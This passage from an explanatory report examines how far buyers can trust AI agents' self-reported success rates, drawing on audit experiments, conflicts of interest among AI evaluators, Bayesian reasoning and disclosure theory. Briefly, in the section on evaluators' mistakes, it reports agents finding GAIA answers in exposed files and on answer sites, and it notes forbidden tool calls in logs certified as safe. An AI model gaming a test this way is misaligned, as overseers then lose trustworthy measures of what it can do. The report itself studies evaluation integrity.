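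Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show which ones mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be strict if plants can still choose lenient firms, and a plant can undermine a generous flat fee with a side payment if nobody checks the readings. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

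The incentive problem in Gujarat's audits is more likely to apply to AI than the figures measured there. A seller of AI agents who can choose its auditor can switch to a more lenient one next year, just as a plant could. But Gujarat's audit firms sold cheap reports that plants needed by law, whereas the best-known AI evaluators depend on their reputation with readers who can examine their published work. The plants also cut their pollution because a regulator could fine them or shut them down, and few sellers of agents face a similar threat.

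Repeat checks would be easy to adopt. Suppose the office agent's auditor regrades 60 of the reported successes and upholds 6 that were actually failures. If a second team regrades a random 12 of the 60, its sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one of those 6.

### Industry funding in medicine

Medical research has far more data on how funding relates to results, but none from an experiment. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The first ratio means that if 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of industry-funded studies would.

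Sloppy methods did not explain the difference. Industry-funded studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A company can get favourable results from well-run studies by comparing its product with a weak treatment or by publishing only some of the studies. It may also mainly fund studies of products that already look promising, which would produce favourable results without bias.

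A seller of agents could similarly run a rival's model in a poor scaffold, and an auditor who checked only whether the test ran correctly would find nothing wrong. Lundh and colleagues also found that the conclusions of industry-funded studies matched their results less often than those of other studies (a risk ratio of 0.83), which is a good reason to read an evaluator's results before its summary.

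However, the risk ratios can't be used to discount a success rate. Dividing the office agent's 95% by 1.27 to get 75%, for example, would be meaningless, because 1.27 describes how often studies are favourable, not how much they exaggerate.

Credit rating agencies are a closer parallel to hired auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies issuing debt and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake.

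### Money and ties in AI evaluation

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning that Accenture's staff will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet, so Anthropic has started with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the company chooses and pays its examiner.

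The payment may be a smaller conflict of interest than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be well under 1% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, and an earlier announcement by Anthropic describes joint work for health companies and government agencies. Accenture's shares also rose 7% in after-hours trading on news of the evaluation deal, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). A harsh report could put that business and the share gain at risk, and together they could be worth much more than the evaluation fee.

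American law restricts what other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Embedded AI evaluation has no settled rules, and Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's own published criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on the fee, but it builds so much on Claude that its operational independence from Anthropic is harder to judge.

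METR, which is also embedding staff at Anthropic, takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens", the units of text for which AI companies charge. The Princeton team behind the reliability tracker thanks OpenAI and Google on its results page for computing credits. The team still reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA.

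Free access matters because agent tests are expensive. One of the Princeton team's earlier web-browsing runs cost $1,577. At that price, testing 15 agents five times each would cost about $118,000. A company could withdraw its credits after an unwelcome result, and an evaluator without other funds would have to run fewer tests.

Evaluators that refuse company money usually rely on philanthropic grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving also supports the Princeton team. These grants don't depend on pleasing the company under test, but evaluators that share a funder are less independent of one another than they appear.

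Epoch AI has also taken money from a company whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for most of the original FrontierMath problems, and a contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing this conflict of interest until around the time OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu later acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

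### The case against METR as a check on Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR in September as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" and gives four reasons.

SE Gyges considers personal ties the most serious objection. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accounting firm would normally consider an auditor to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. SE Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks its disclosure understates the problem.

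METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This matters less than it seems for checking a success rate, because a random sample of 60 logs estimates the rate about as precisely for a million tasks as for 10,000. Sampling helps much less with finding out what a large company is doing that nobody has logged.

SE Gyges points out that free tokens are worth money, and that Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this cannot be proved.

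SE Gyges puts evaluators' lack of legal authority last. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't bar its supervisors. METR has some leverage because it can publish its risk analysis without Anthropic's consent, but only while it has something recent to publish.

In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had never intended to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that METR needs to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. The people best able to evaluate Anthropic are therefore quite likely to know people who work there.

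In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated the readings avoided this problem. They had plenty of experience measuring pollution but were certified for a different class of plant, so they would never compete for the same clients. A university or government institute could do similar work on AI evaluations if it had access to the same evidence as the original evaluator.

METR has published criticism of Anthropic, including in its October review, which is evidence against the suspicion that its ties to the company make it lenient. But nobody knows what an evaluator without those ties would have written with the same access. The Gujarat researchers could measure bias because they had a second reading from the same plant, whereas no second evaluator has published a review of the internal evidence METR saw. Outsiders can't check the November assessment against that evidence either, because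 Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Accenture and METR could each review a sample of the other's findings, although Anthropic would have chosen both evaluators.

### How evaluators' honest mistakes came to light

In *Why donate?*, METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. But independent funding can't prevent ordinary mistakes, and some of the most careful evaluators have made serious ones.

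The Princeton team's first formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The formula divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted that ratio from 1. It used a version of the variance meant for estimating the variance of a population from a small sample. With five runs, this made the variance too large by a factor of 5/4, so every task with mixed results scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula replaced with zero.

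An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in three. Under the corrected formula, (2p − 1)^2, they score 0.36 and 0.04. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would average about 0.33 under the old formula and 0.49 under the new one. The mistake made agents look less consistent than they were, which strengthened the paper's main argument. The team says the general trend still holds after the correction.

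Four readers of the preprint, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently reported the error. They didn't need access to the models, because anyone can put four successes out of five into a published formula and see that it returns zero.

Princeton's scaffold had a different problem. Agents could find the answers to GAIA in three ways. A folder they could open held a file with the correct answer. The names of other folders revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. Agents could also browse to websites that host the answers, and the team found that they had done so many times. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, blocked common sites and published the changes. It credits Adam Stein and David Brown with exposing this kind of leak across many benchmarks.

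The same audit also found faults that had lowered scores. Agents had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked a piece of software. Readers who knew only about the leaked answers would have missed this and expected the old scores to be too high.

METR's mistakes have also hurt some companies and helped others. The scoring bug that Kirgis and colleagues cite from METR's own report understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, which hurt the company under evaluation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that helped several companies. Until March 2026, METR's method for fitting success rates to task lengths included an extra penalty, so it did not find the curve that best matched the data. Correcting this lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's summary on PulseAugur.

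In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because they had confusing instructions, were easy for the agent to exploit, or had scoring errors.

Outsiders can check METR's calculations where it has published the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) ran a new analysis with code written almost entirely by AI. METR treats the time a task takes a person as exactly known, although some estimates rest on only a few attempts. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

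The doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. This possible bias has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

In Gujarat, the auditors' errors mostly favoured the plants that paid them. The known errors at Princeton and METR raised some scores and lowered others, as honest mistakes usually would, but they are too few to rule out a slight bias.

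### How long errors last

Publication lets outsiders find an evaluation's errors, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks for them. The Princeton team corrected its formula within months of the preprint, while METR's curve-fitting mistake lasted about a year. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public from 2024, but OpenAI didn't report how common they were until February 2026.

Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for unpublished company results, because undiscovered errors are missing from the data. Finding the known errors took inside information or unusual powers. Government action was needed to establish how misleading Presto's drive-through figure was, and the client who corrected Intercom could see its own chats and bills. Anthropic found its missing logs only while preparing material for METR.

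An error in the office agent's grader could last much longer. Suppose the true success rate is 88%, but the seller believes and announces that it is 95%. A customer who set 20 of the 400 tasks would expect one failure at the announced rate and two or three at the true one, which is too small a difference to notice. The customers could discover the error by pooling their records, but they probably don't know who the other customers are.

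### Which kinds of independence have evidence behind them

Third-party status alone does not ensure accurate audits, since every auditor in the Gujarat experiment was a third party. Strong experimental evidence supports combining random assignment of auditors, outside payment and repeat checks, but it comes from only one industry in one state. In medicine, company funding is associated with favourable results, but the evidence doesn't show how much of this is due to the money and how much to companies' choice of what to fund.

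SE Gyges's objection about revocable access has more evidence behind it than its place at the end of the list suggests. Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas the reformed plants in the experiment couldn't dismiss their auditors. The experiment provides less evidence about friendships. Random assignment probably separated many auditors from familiar clients, but the researchers didn't measure the effect of that separation. None of this evidence isolates the effect of free computing credits or a right to publish.

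If the office agent's seller insists on choosing and paying the auditor, buyers can still ask for a random sample to be regraded by a second team that they choose. This is only part of the Gujarat package, and a lenient auditor might still win next year's contract. But the second team would catch some false successes, whether the first auditor was lenient or made a mistake.

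## How much a self-reported figure should change a reader's mind

Most buyers have to judge the office agent's 95% without an audit. How far they should believe it depends on how easily a worse agent could have led to the same announcement. Bayes' rule turns that comparison into a number. In odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A buyer who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 changes the odds to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

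### The calculation for 380 successes in 400

Suppose the agent's true success rate is either 95% or 85%, and the buyer starts with even odds. The chance of completing at least 380 of 400 independent tasks is about 56% for an agent with a true rate of 95%, and about one in five billion for an agent with a true rate of 85%. If the buyer knew that the seller had run a single honest test and would report any result, a reported score of at least 380 would make the buyer almost certain that the true rate is 95%.

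Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the seller would have announced such a figure whatever the agent's true rate. The cause could be a lenient grader, discarded failures or a series of trials that ended when one looked good, as well as plain dishonesty. The chance of the announcement is then:

- 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1, or about 0.60, if the true rate is 95%
- 0.9 × (almost 0) + 0.1, or about 0.10, if the true rate is 85%

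The likelihood ratio is about 6, so even odds that the announced figure is right become 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. For a buyer with 10,000 tasks a month, the announced figure implies 500 failures and the alternative implies 1,500, so the buyer should plan for an average of about 640 (0.86 × 500 + 0.14 × 1,500).

A bigger test would hardly help. For 3,800 successes in 4,000 tasks, the ratio is 5.7, slightly lower than before because an agent with a true rate of exactly 95% reaches 95% only about half the time in a very large test. Even if a good agent were certain to produce the figure, the ratio would be 1/0.1 = 10, which would turn even odds into a 91% probability. More tasks can't raise the ratio above 10, because they don't reduce the 10% in the denominator.

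An outside check can make a self-reported figure stronger evidence. If the check cuts the chance of a misleading figure from 10% to 1%, the likelihood ratio rises to (0.99 × 0.56 + 0.01) / 0.01, or about 56, and a reader who started at even odds would then be 98% confident in the claim.

Courts face the same problem with DNA evidence. A laboratory can report a match between a suspect and someone else's sample because the two people happen to share a DNA profile, or because the laboratory made a mistake. Urbaniak gives the likelihood ratio as 1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)), where RMP is the chance of a coincidental match and FPP is the chance of a false positive. If RMP is one in a billion and FPP is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000. Comparing more of the DNA might reduce RMP to one in a trillion, but the ratio would stay at about 1,000 because the laboratory would be just as likely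 to mix up samples.

### Changing the assumptions

The 10% is an assumption, and nobody has measured how often sellers of agents publish misleading figures. The starting odds are also a judgment. Agents using the leading models failed four in ten of the everyday tasks in ShellBench, which is a reason to start with less than even odds that an office agent succeeds 95% of the time.

| Chance of a misleading figure | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a 95% rate, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
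|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 70% | 37% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 86% | 60% |
| 5% | 11.6 | 92% | 74% |
| 1% | 56 | 98% | 93% |

A buyer who doesn't want to guess the chance of a misleading figure can work backwards from the confidence they need. Going from even odds to 95% confidence requires a ratio of 19, which means the chance of a misleading figure must be about 3% or less. The buyer then only has to decide whether the chance is that low for this seller. 3% might be reasonable for a large developer's score on a public exam, given how closely Epoch AI's reruns matched the reported scores, but it would be too optimistic for a seller that picked its own customers and graded its own work.

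Some of the other assumptions matter less. The ratio is still about 6 if tasks from the same customer tend to fail together, so that the 400 tasks carry only as much information as 83 independent ones. It is also about 6 if the alternative to 95% is a true rate of 90%. But if the alternative is 93%, the ratio falls below 4, because an honest test of 400 tasks can't separate two rates that close together.

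The calculation also assumes that sellers of good and bad agents are equally likely to publish a misleading figure. A seller whose agent really succeeds 95% of the time has less need to publish one, but even if such sellers never did, the ratio would fall only from 6.0 to 5.6.

The exact number can matter more. The calculation used the chance of 380 or more successes, but the seller announced exactly 380. An honest test of a 95% agent gives exactly 380 about 9% of the time. Suppose a big customer refuses to buy any agent below 95%, so every misleading announcement claims exactly 380. The ratio is then (0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1) / 0.1, or only 1.8. If misleading figures were spread evenly from 380 to 400, the ratio would be about 18. A result that only just meets a sales target deserves more suspicion than the same result with no target.

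### Publishing the best of several results

A seller can mislead buyers by running several tests and publishing only the best result, even if every measurement is correct. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and takes a 100-task test. Its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of two independent runs averages about 82%, and the best of ten averages about 86%. The chance of scoring at least 86% is 8% in a single run, but rises to 57% if the seller can pick the best of ten.

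The gain from reporting the best of several runs depends on how much the scores vary. An agent that always completes the same 80 tasks gains nothing from repeating the test. The gain is also smaller on a larger test. With 400 tasks, an agent with a true rate of 80% would average about 83% on the best of ten runs. If the office agent's true rate is 85%, picking the best run can't explain its reported figure, because the best of ten 400-task runs would average only about 88%.

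Reporting only the best trial is more misleading when the trials involve different customers. Some customers set easier tasks than others, so results can vary far more than they would by chance alone. If an agent succeeds 85% of the time on average and the standard deviation between trials is 5 points, the best of ten trials will be about 93%. The seller could report everything about that trial truthfully, including its logs, and still give buyers a badly inflated estimate.

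A seller can remove the benefit of luck by settling on one version of the agent, testing it once more on new tasks and reporting only that result. The agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks but scored 86% on its best run would have an expected score of 80% on the new test.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025, this kind of selection was the subject of a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

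Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some developers could test several unreleased variants in private and publish only their preferred variant's score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, ahead of its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

Two identical copies of one model were submitted to see how much a developer might gain. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

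LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but when a developer publishes the higher of two noisy scores, the noise tends to make the published score too high. The copies' margins were about 21 points in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, the higher score of two identical copies would average about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 21 points too high.

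LMArena had a stronger objection to the researchers' simulation. Their paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

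LMArena also argued that it is good to help developers find their best model. This is fair when the variants really differ, because users then get a better model. But the best score in a group usually reflects both real quality and luck, and measuring how much of each requires new data.

The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues thought only certain developers knew they could test many variants, whereas LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could do so if there was capacity. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

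A developer can also submit a version that the public won't get. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was customised to appeal to human voters. The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. The first score alone would have misled a reader about the ordinary version, just as o3's December result would have misled a customer who relied on it.

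#### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. LMArena adopted a milder policy in May 2025. If more than 10 models had been tested privately in parallel, it treated the released model's score as "provisional" until that model received 2,000 new votes.

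The policy has since become stricter in one respect. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, the score of any model that was tested anonymously before release is preliminary until it has enough new votes, though the policy no longer specifies how many. Developers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

New votes correct for the luck in the winning score, but they don't show how many variants a developer tried or how badly the others did. That information would help readers judge whether the winner was tuned to the leaderboard's voters. The leaderboard's finances may also make strict rules harder to impose. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaderboard sells evaluations to model developers and other companies, and that these sales now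 bring in $100 million a year at the current rate.

Arena now scores agents as well as chatbots. In October 2026, it changed how it measures their reliability with command-line tools. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says the old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed real errors, so a language model now judges each command. A reader who sees an agent's score jump that month can at least find out that the method changed.

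### What a seller's silence suggests

Buyers of the office agent don't know how many trials the seller ran or what happened to the tasks it left out. Economists have studied what buyers should conclude when a seller who can't lie chooses to say nothing.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers can count the apples afterwards, so any statement about them has to be true. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

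The same reasoning applies to a whole market. The seller with the fullest box gains by announcing the number. Buyers then expect less from the sellers who stay silent, so the seller with the next fullest box gains by announcing too. This continues until only sellers with nothing to offer are silent, a process economists call unravelling. Grossman shows that it also works with only one seller, because buyers compare what the seller said with what the seller could have said.

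Suppose the office agent's seller admits leaving out 100 abandoned tasks but doesn't reveal how many of them the agent had finished. If the agent had finished all 100, the seller could have included them and advertised 96%. If it had finished 90, the seller could have advertised 94% (470 of 500) without having to explain any exclusions. A buyer who follows Grossman's argument to the end assumes that the agent finished none of them and treats the 95% as 76%.

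Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misstate them. Buyers suspect that anything withheld is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers should assume the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. If a company publishes three scores from twelve comparable tests, and the lowest is 88%, a reader should assume the other nine are 88% or lower.

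#### Why silence is weaker evidence in practice

These conclusions depend on the seller having the information, and on buyers knowing that the seller has it. A seller that never ran the office agent eight times on the same task has no pass^8 figure to withhold. The test costs money, and a seller may decide that even an excellent result wouldn't bring in enough sales to cover the cost. Many of the developers in the AI Agent Index that disclosed no outside testing may not have commissioned any.

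*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling stops when the audience doesn't know whether the speaker has the information. A speaker with bad news can then pass for one with no news.

A seller's failure to publish a reliability figure is some evidence that its agent is erratic, even if many sellers have never measured, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose half of all agents are consistent and half are erratic, half the sellers of each kind have measured their agent, and only those with good results publish them. Out of 100 sellers, 25 publish and 75 stay silent. The silent sellers include 25 who know their agent is erratic and 50 who never measured, half of whom also have an erratic agent. The chance that a silent seller's agent is erratic is therefore 50 out of 75, or 67%, compared with 50% for all sellers. If 90% of sellers had measured, the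 chance would be 91%.

A reader should trust a figure much less when the seller omits something every seller must know than when it omits a result that requires an expensive experiment. The office agent's seller may never have measured pass^8, but it probably knows how many trials it ran.

Buyers also have to notice what is missing. In *The Informational Role of Warranties*, the customers know that the box could hold 100 apples. But a first-time buyer of an agent may not know that sellers can exclude abandoned tasks, and so wouldn't be suspicious when the number of abandoned tasks is left out.

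People tend to be too trusting even when they know that information is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they predicted receivers' reactions accurately. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that buys one agent every few years gets very little such feedback, so its seller may do better by staying quiet than the theory predicts.

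Finally, the argument holds only if somebody can verify the statements. Buyers can count apples, but they can't check a claim that an agent "resolves" 95% of requests until the seller defines "resolves". Milgrom notes that his model also assumes that buyers can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". For the office agent, only a person with access to the seller's records could come close to verifying that.

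### What adds to a figure's weight or takes away from it

Readers can judge any feature of an announcement by how much it lowers the chance that a worse agent would have led to the same announcement.

An unfavourable result usually lowers a reader's estimate of an agent's reliability a great deal. When OpenAI reported that Operator had failed to ask for confirmation in 8% of the cases where it should have, readers had little reason to suspect that the company had exaggerated the failures, although the true rate could have been higher. Unfavourable results also make the favourable ones in the same document somewhat more believable, since they show the company publishes at least some bad news. A company can exploit this by admitting a small fault and leaving out a large one, so the admission should concern something buyers care about.

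Whether a result is unfavourable to a company depends on what the company wants to prove. Operator's 1% score on biology tasks helped OpenAI's case for releasing it, but a low score on office work would have been an admission against OpenAI's interest.

Results that rivals could easily refute also deserve more weight. If a company publishes a publicly available model's score on a public benchmark and names the scaffold, a competitor can rerun the test within days and embarrass the company if the score is wrong. This protects readers only against errors that a rerun would expose, such as a false number, and only if someone has a reason to do the rerun. Meta's rivals had every reason to examine its Llama 4 score, but few people would spend money to refute a small company's claim about an office agent.

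A self-reported figure should count for more if the seller published its test plan in advance. If the seller announces in March that it will test a particular version on the first 400 tasks that customers set in April, and will publish the result in May, it can't quietly run ten trials and report only the best. It could still withhold the result if April went badly, but everyone who had read the plan would notice.

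A vaguely worded figure should change a reader's mind less than a precise one. A reader should take "more than 90%" to mean about 91%, because a seller with 95% would have had reason to say so. "Up to 95%" describes only the best result and puts no lower limit on the others.

A seller can also back a claim with money. Grossman argues that when buyers can't verify a product's quality but can see whether it breaks down, a warranty can replace a verified statement. If the office agent's seller promised $10 for every failed task to a customer with 10,000 tasks a month, it would pay $5,000 a month at a 95% success rate and $15,000 at 85%. A seller that knew its agent's true rate was 85% would be reluctant to make the offer.

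A warranty works only when customers notice failures and can prove them. Charging by result resembles a warranty because the seller earns nothing from a failure. But if a case counts as resolved when the customer simply doesn't reply, as it can at Intercom, the client may pay for failures too.

More announcements from the same seller add less evidence than they seem to. If the seller repeats its trial with the same lenient grader and reports 95% again, the same fault could explain both figures, and their combined likelihood ratio still can't exceed 10. A figure from an outside tester whose possible mistakes are independent of the seller's is much stronger evidence. If the seller's figure and the tester's each have a likelihood ratio of 6, the two multiply to 36, which raises a 50% probability to 97%.

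## What has to be published for a figure to be checked

If the seller published enough for others to check the office agent's 95% success rate, buyers wouldn't have to guess how misleading it might be. The twelve items in the table would expose most of the errors that can distort such a figure. Both the 95% claim and the entries in the last column are hypothetical.

| What to publish | Error it can expose | Entry for the office agent |
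|---|---|---|
| Agent version | A change during or after the trial | Version 3.2, with the exact model name; no updates from April 1 to 30 |
| Scaffold | Help that ordinary buyers won't get | The standard product, but engineers rewrote the prompts for 3 customers |
| Task source and sampling | An easy selection of tasks | All 500 tasks that 20 volunteer firms set in April |
| Attempts | A best-of-several score | One per task |
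| Grader | False successes | A program checked the calendar, mailbox or file for 260 successes; the other 120 counted because nobody complained |
| Exclusions | Hidden failures | 100 tasks that users abandoned, 30 of them after the agent had finished |
| Human help | Work the agent didn't do | Staff completed 15 of the 380 successes |
| Cost | A setting too expensive for normal use | $0.40 per task in model fees |
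| Per-task results | Failures concentrated in one customer or type of work | A file with 500 rows |
| Logs | Shortcuts and harmful actions | Complete for all 500 tasks, open to an auditor |
| Other tests run | Selective reporting | Three earlier trials, with rates of 84%, 86% and 88% |
| Who paid | Conflicts of interest | The seller, which also gave the 20 firms free use |

All of these entries are consistent with 380 successes in 400 tasks. But a reader can calculate from the full record that the agent completed 395 tasks without help (380 − 15 + 30) out of the 500 that customers set, or 79%. If a tenth of the 120 unchecked successes were false, the rate would be 77%. Assuming the four trials were about the same size, they averaged 88% by the seller's method of counting.

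The entries that lower the figure are mostly simple totals, such as the number of abandoned tasks. A seller that refuses to publish its logs could still publish these totals, because they reveal nothing about any customer.

For each task, the results file needs to list only a customer code, the type of task and the result. A reader could use the customer codes to calculate how strongly failures cluster by customer, instead of assuming a correlation. A law firm could look up the success rate for legal work, or see that the trial included only a dozen legal tasks.

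### What benchmark papers disclose

Published results are often hard to reconstruct even when the benchmark is public. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite. The testers had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold's version label had since changed.

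They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five kinds of disclosure, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Eight of the papers covered agents, and four covered older static tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions.

| | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
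| Model settings, attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scaffold category, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent papers' average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data. Without it, the average would fall to 0.36. They suggest that the category lowers the average, but the gap comes from the categories for benchmark details, cost and the breakdown of failures.

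No agent paper got full marks for its scaffold and environment, mainly because none identified the environment precisely. Developers often refer to a container by a tag such as "latest", which they can later attach to different contents. A digest is a code calculated from the contents, so it changes whenever they do. A model's public name can be as unreliable as a tag, because providers sometimes replace the model behind it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore ask for the date of every run. "Version 3.2" in the office agent's record would be much more useful with a digest.

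One person did all the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second scorer could reasonably change two or three entries. Changing three agent scores by half a point each would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would probably remain. Twelve papers are too few to represent the field, and the scores don't show how companies describe their own tests. SWE-bench's original paper scored only 0.20, partly because it predates most scaffolds people now use with the benchmark.

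The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the testing software should write the record automatically, because reviewers can't easily notice missing information.

Their categories don't cover human help, other tests, funding or which attempts a tester excluded. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular software projects for training and testing agents and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing a count, and others included them in the score without saying so. A tester who uses this software unmodified may therefore hide exclusions unintentionally.

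The rule for turning attempts into a score can change the result substantially. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs under different rules, without rerunning any agent. On MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On tau-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

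They propose that testers publish a "rollout card" with every score, containing the logs, the scoring rule and a list of whatever the score ignores. For the office agent, that list would include the 100 abandoned tasks. Researchers can also use saved logs to investigate questions that the original testers didn't ask. In one public set of logs, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

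Some public leaderboards already publish almost enough for their figures to be checked. Kirgis and colleagues note that SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their results.

### What sellers of agents disclose

Commercial products usually come with much less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) found documented third-party testing for only 3 of 30 prominent agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. For most of the others, it found neither third-party testing nor internal safety results.

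Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, including test results and known incidents. They found nothing for 66% of the entries on business agents, the products most similar to the office agent, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

Some developers publish results for the language model but not for the agent they built on it. The model's results can't show whether the software built around it lets it email the wrong person. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes a criticism that many companies in the survey leave out results for the agent. The AI Agent Index found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

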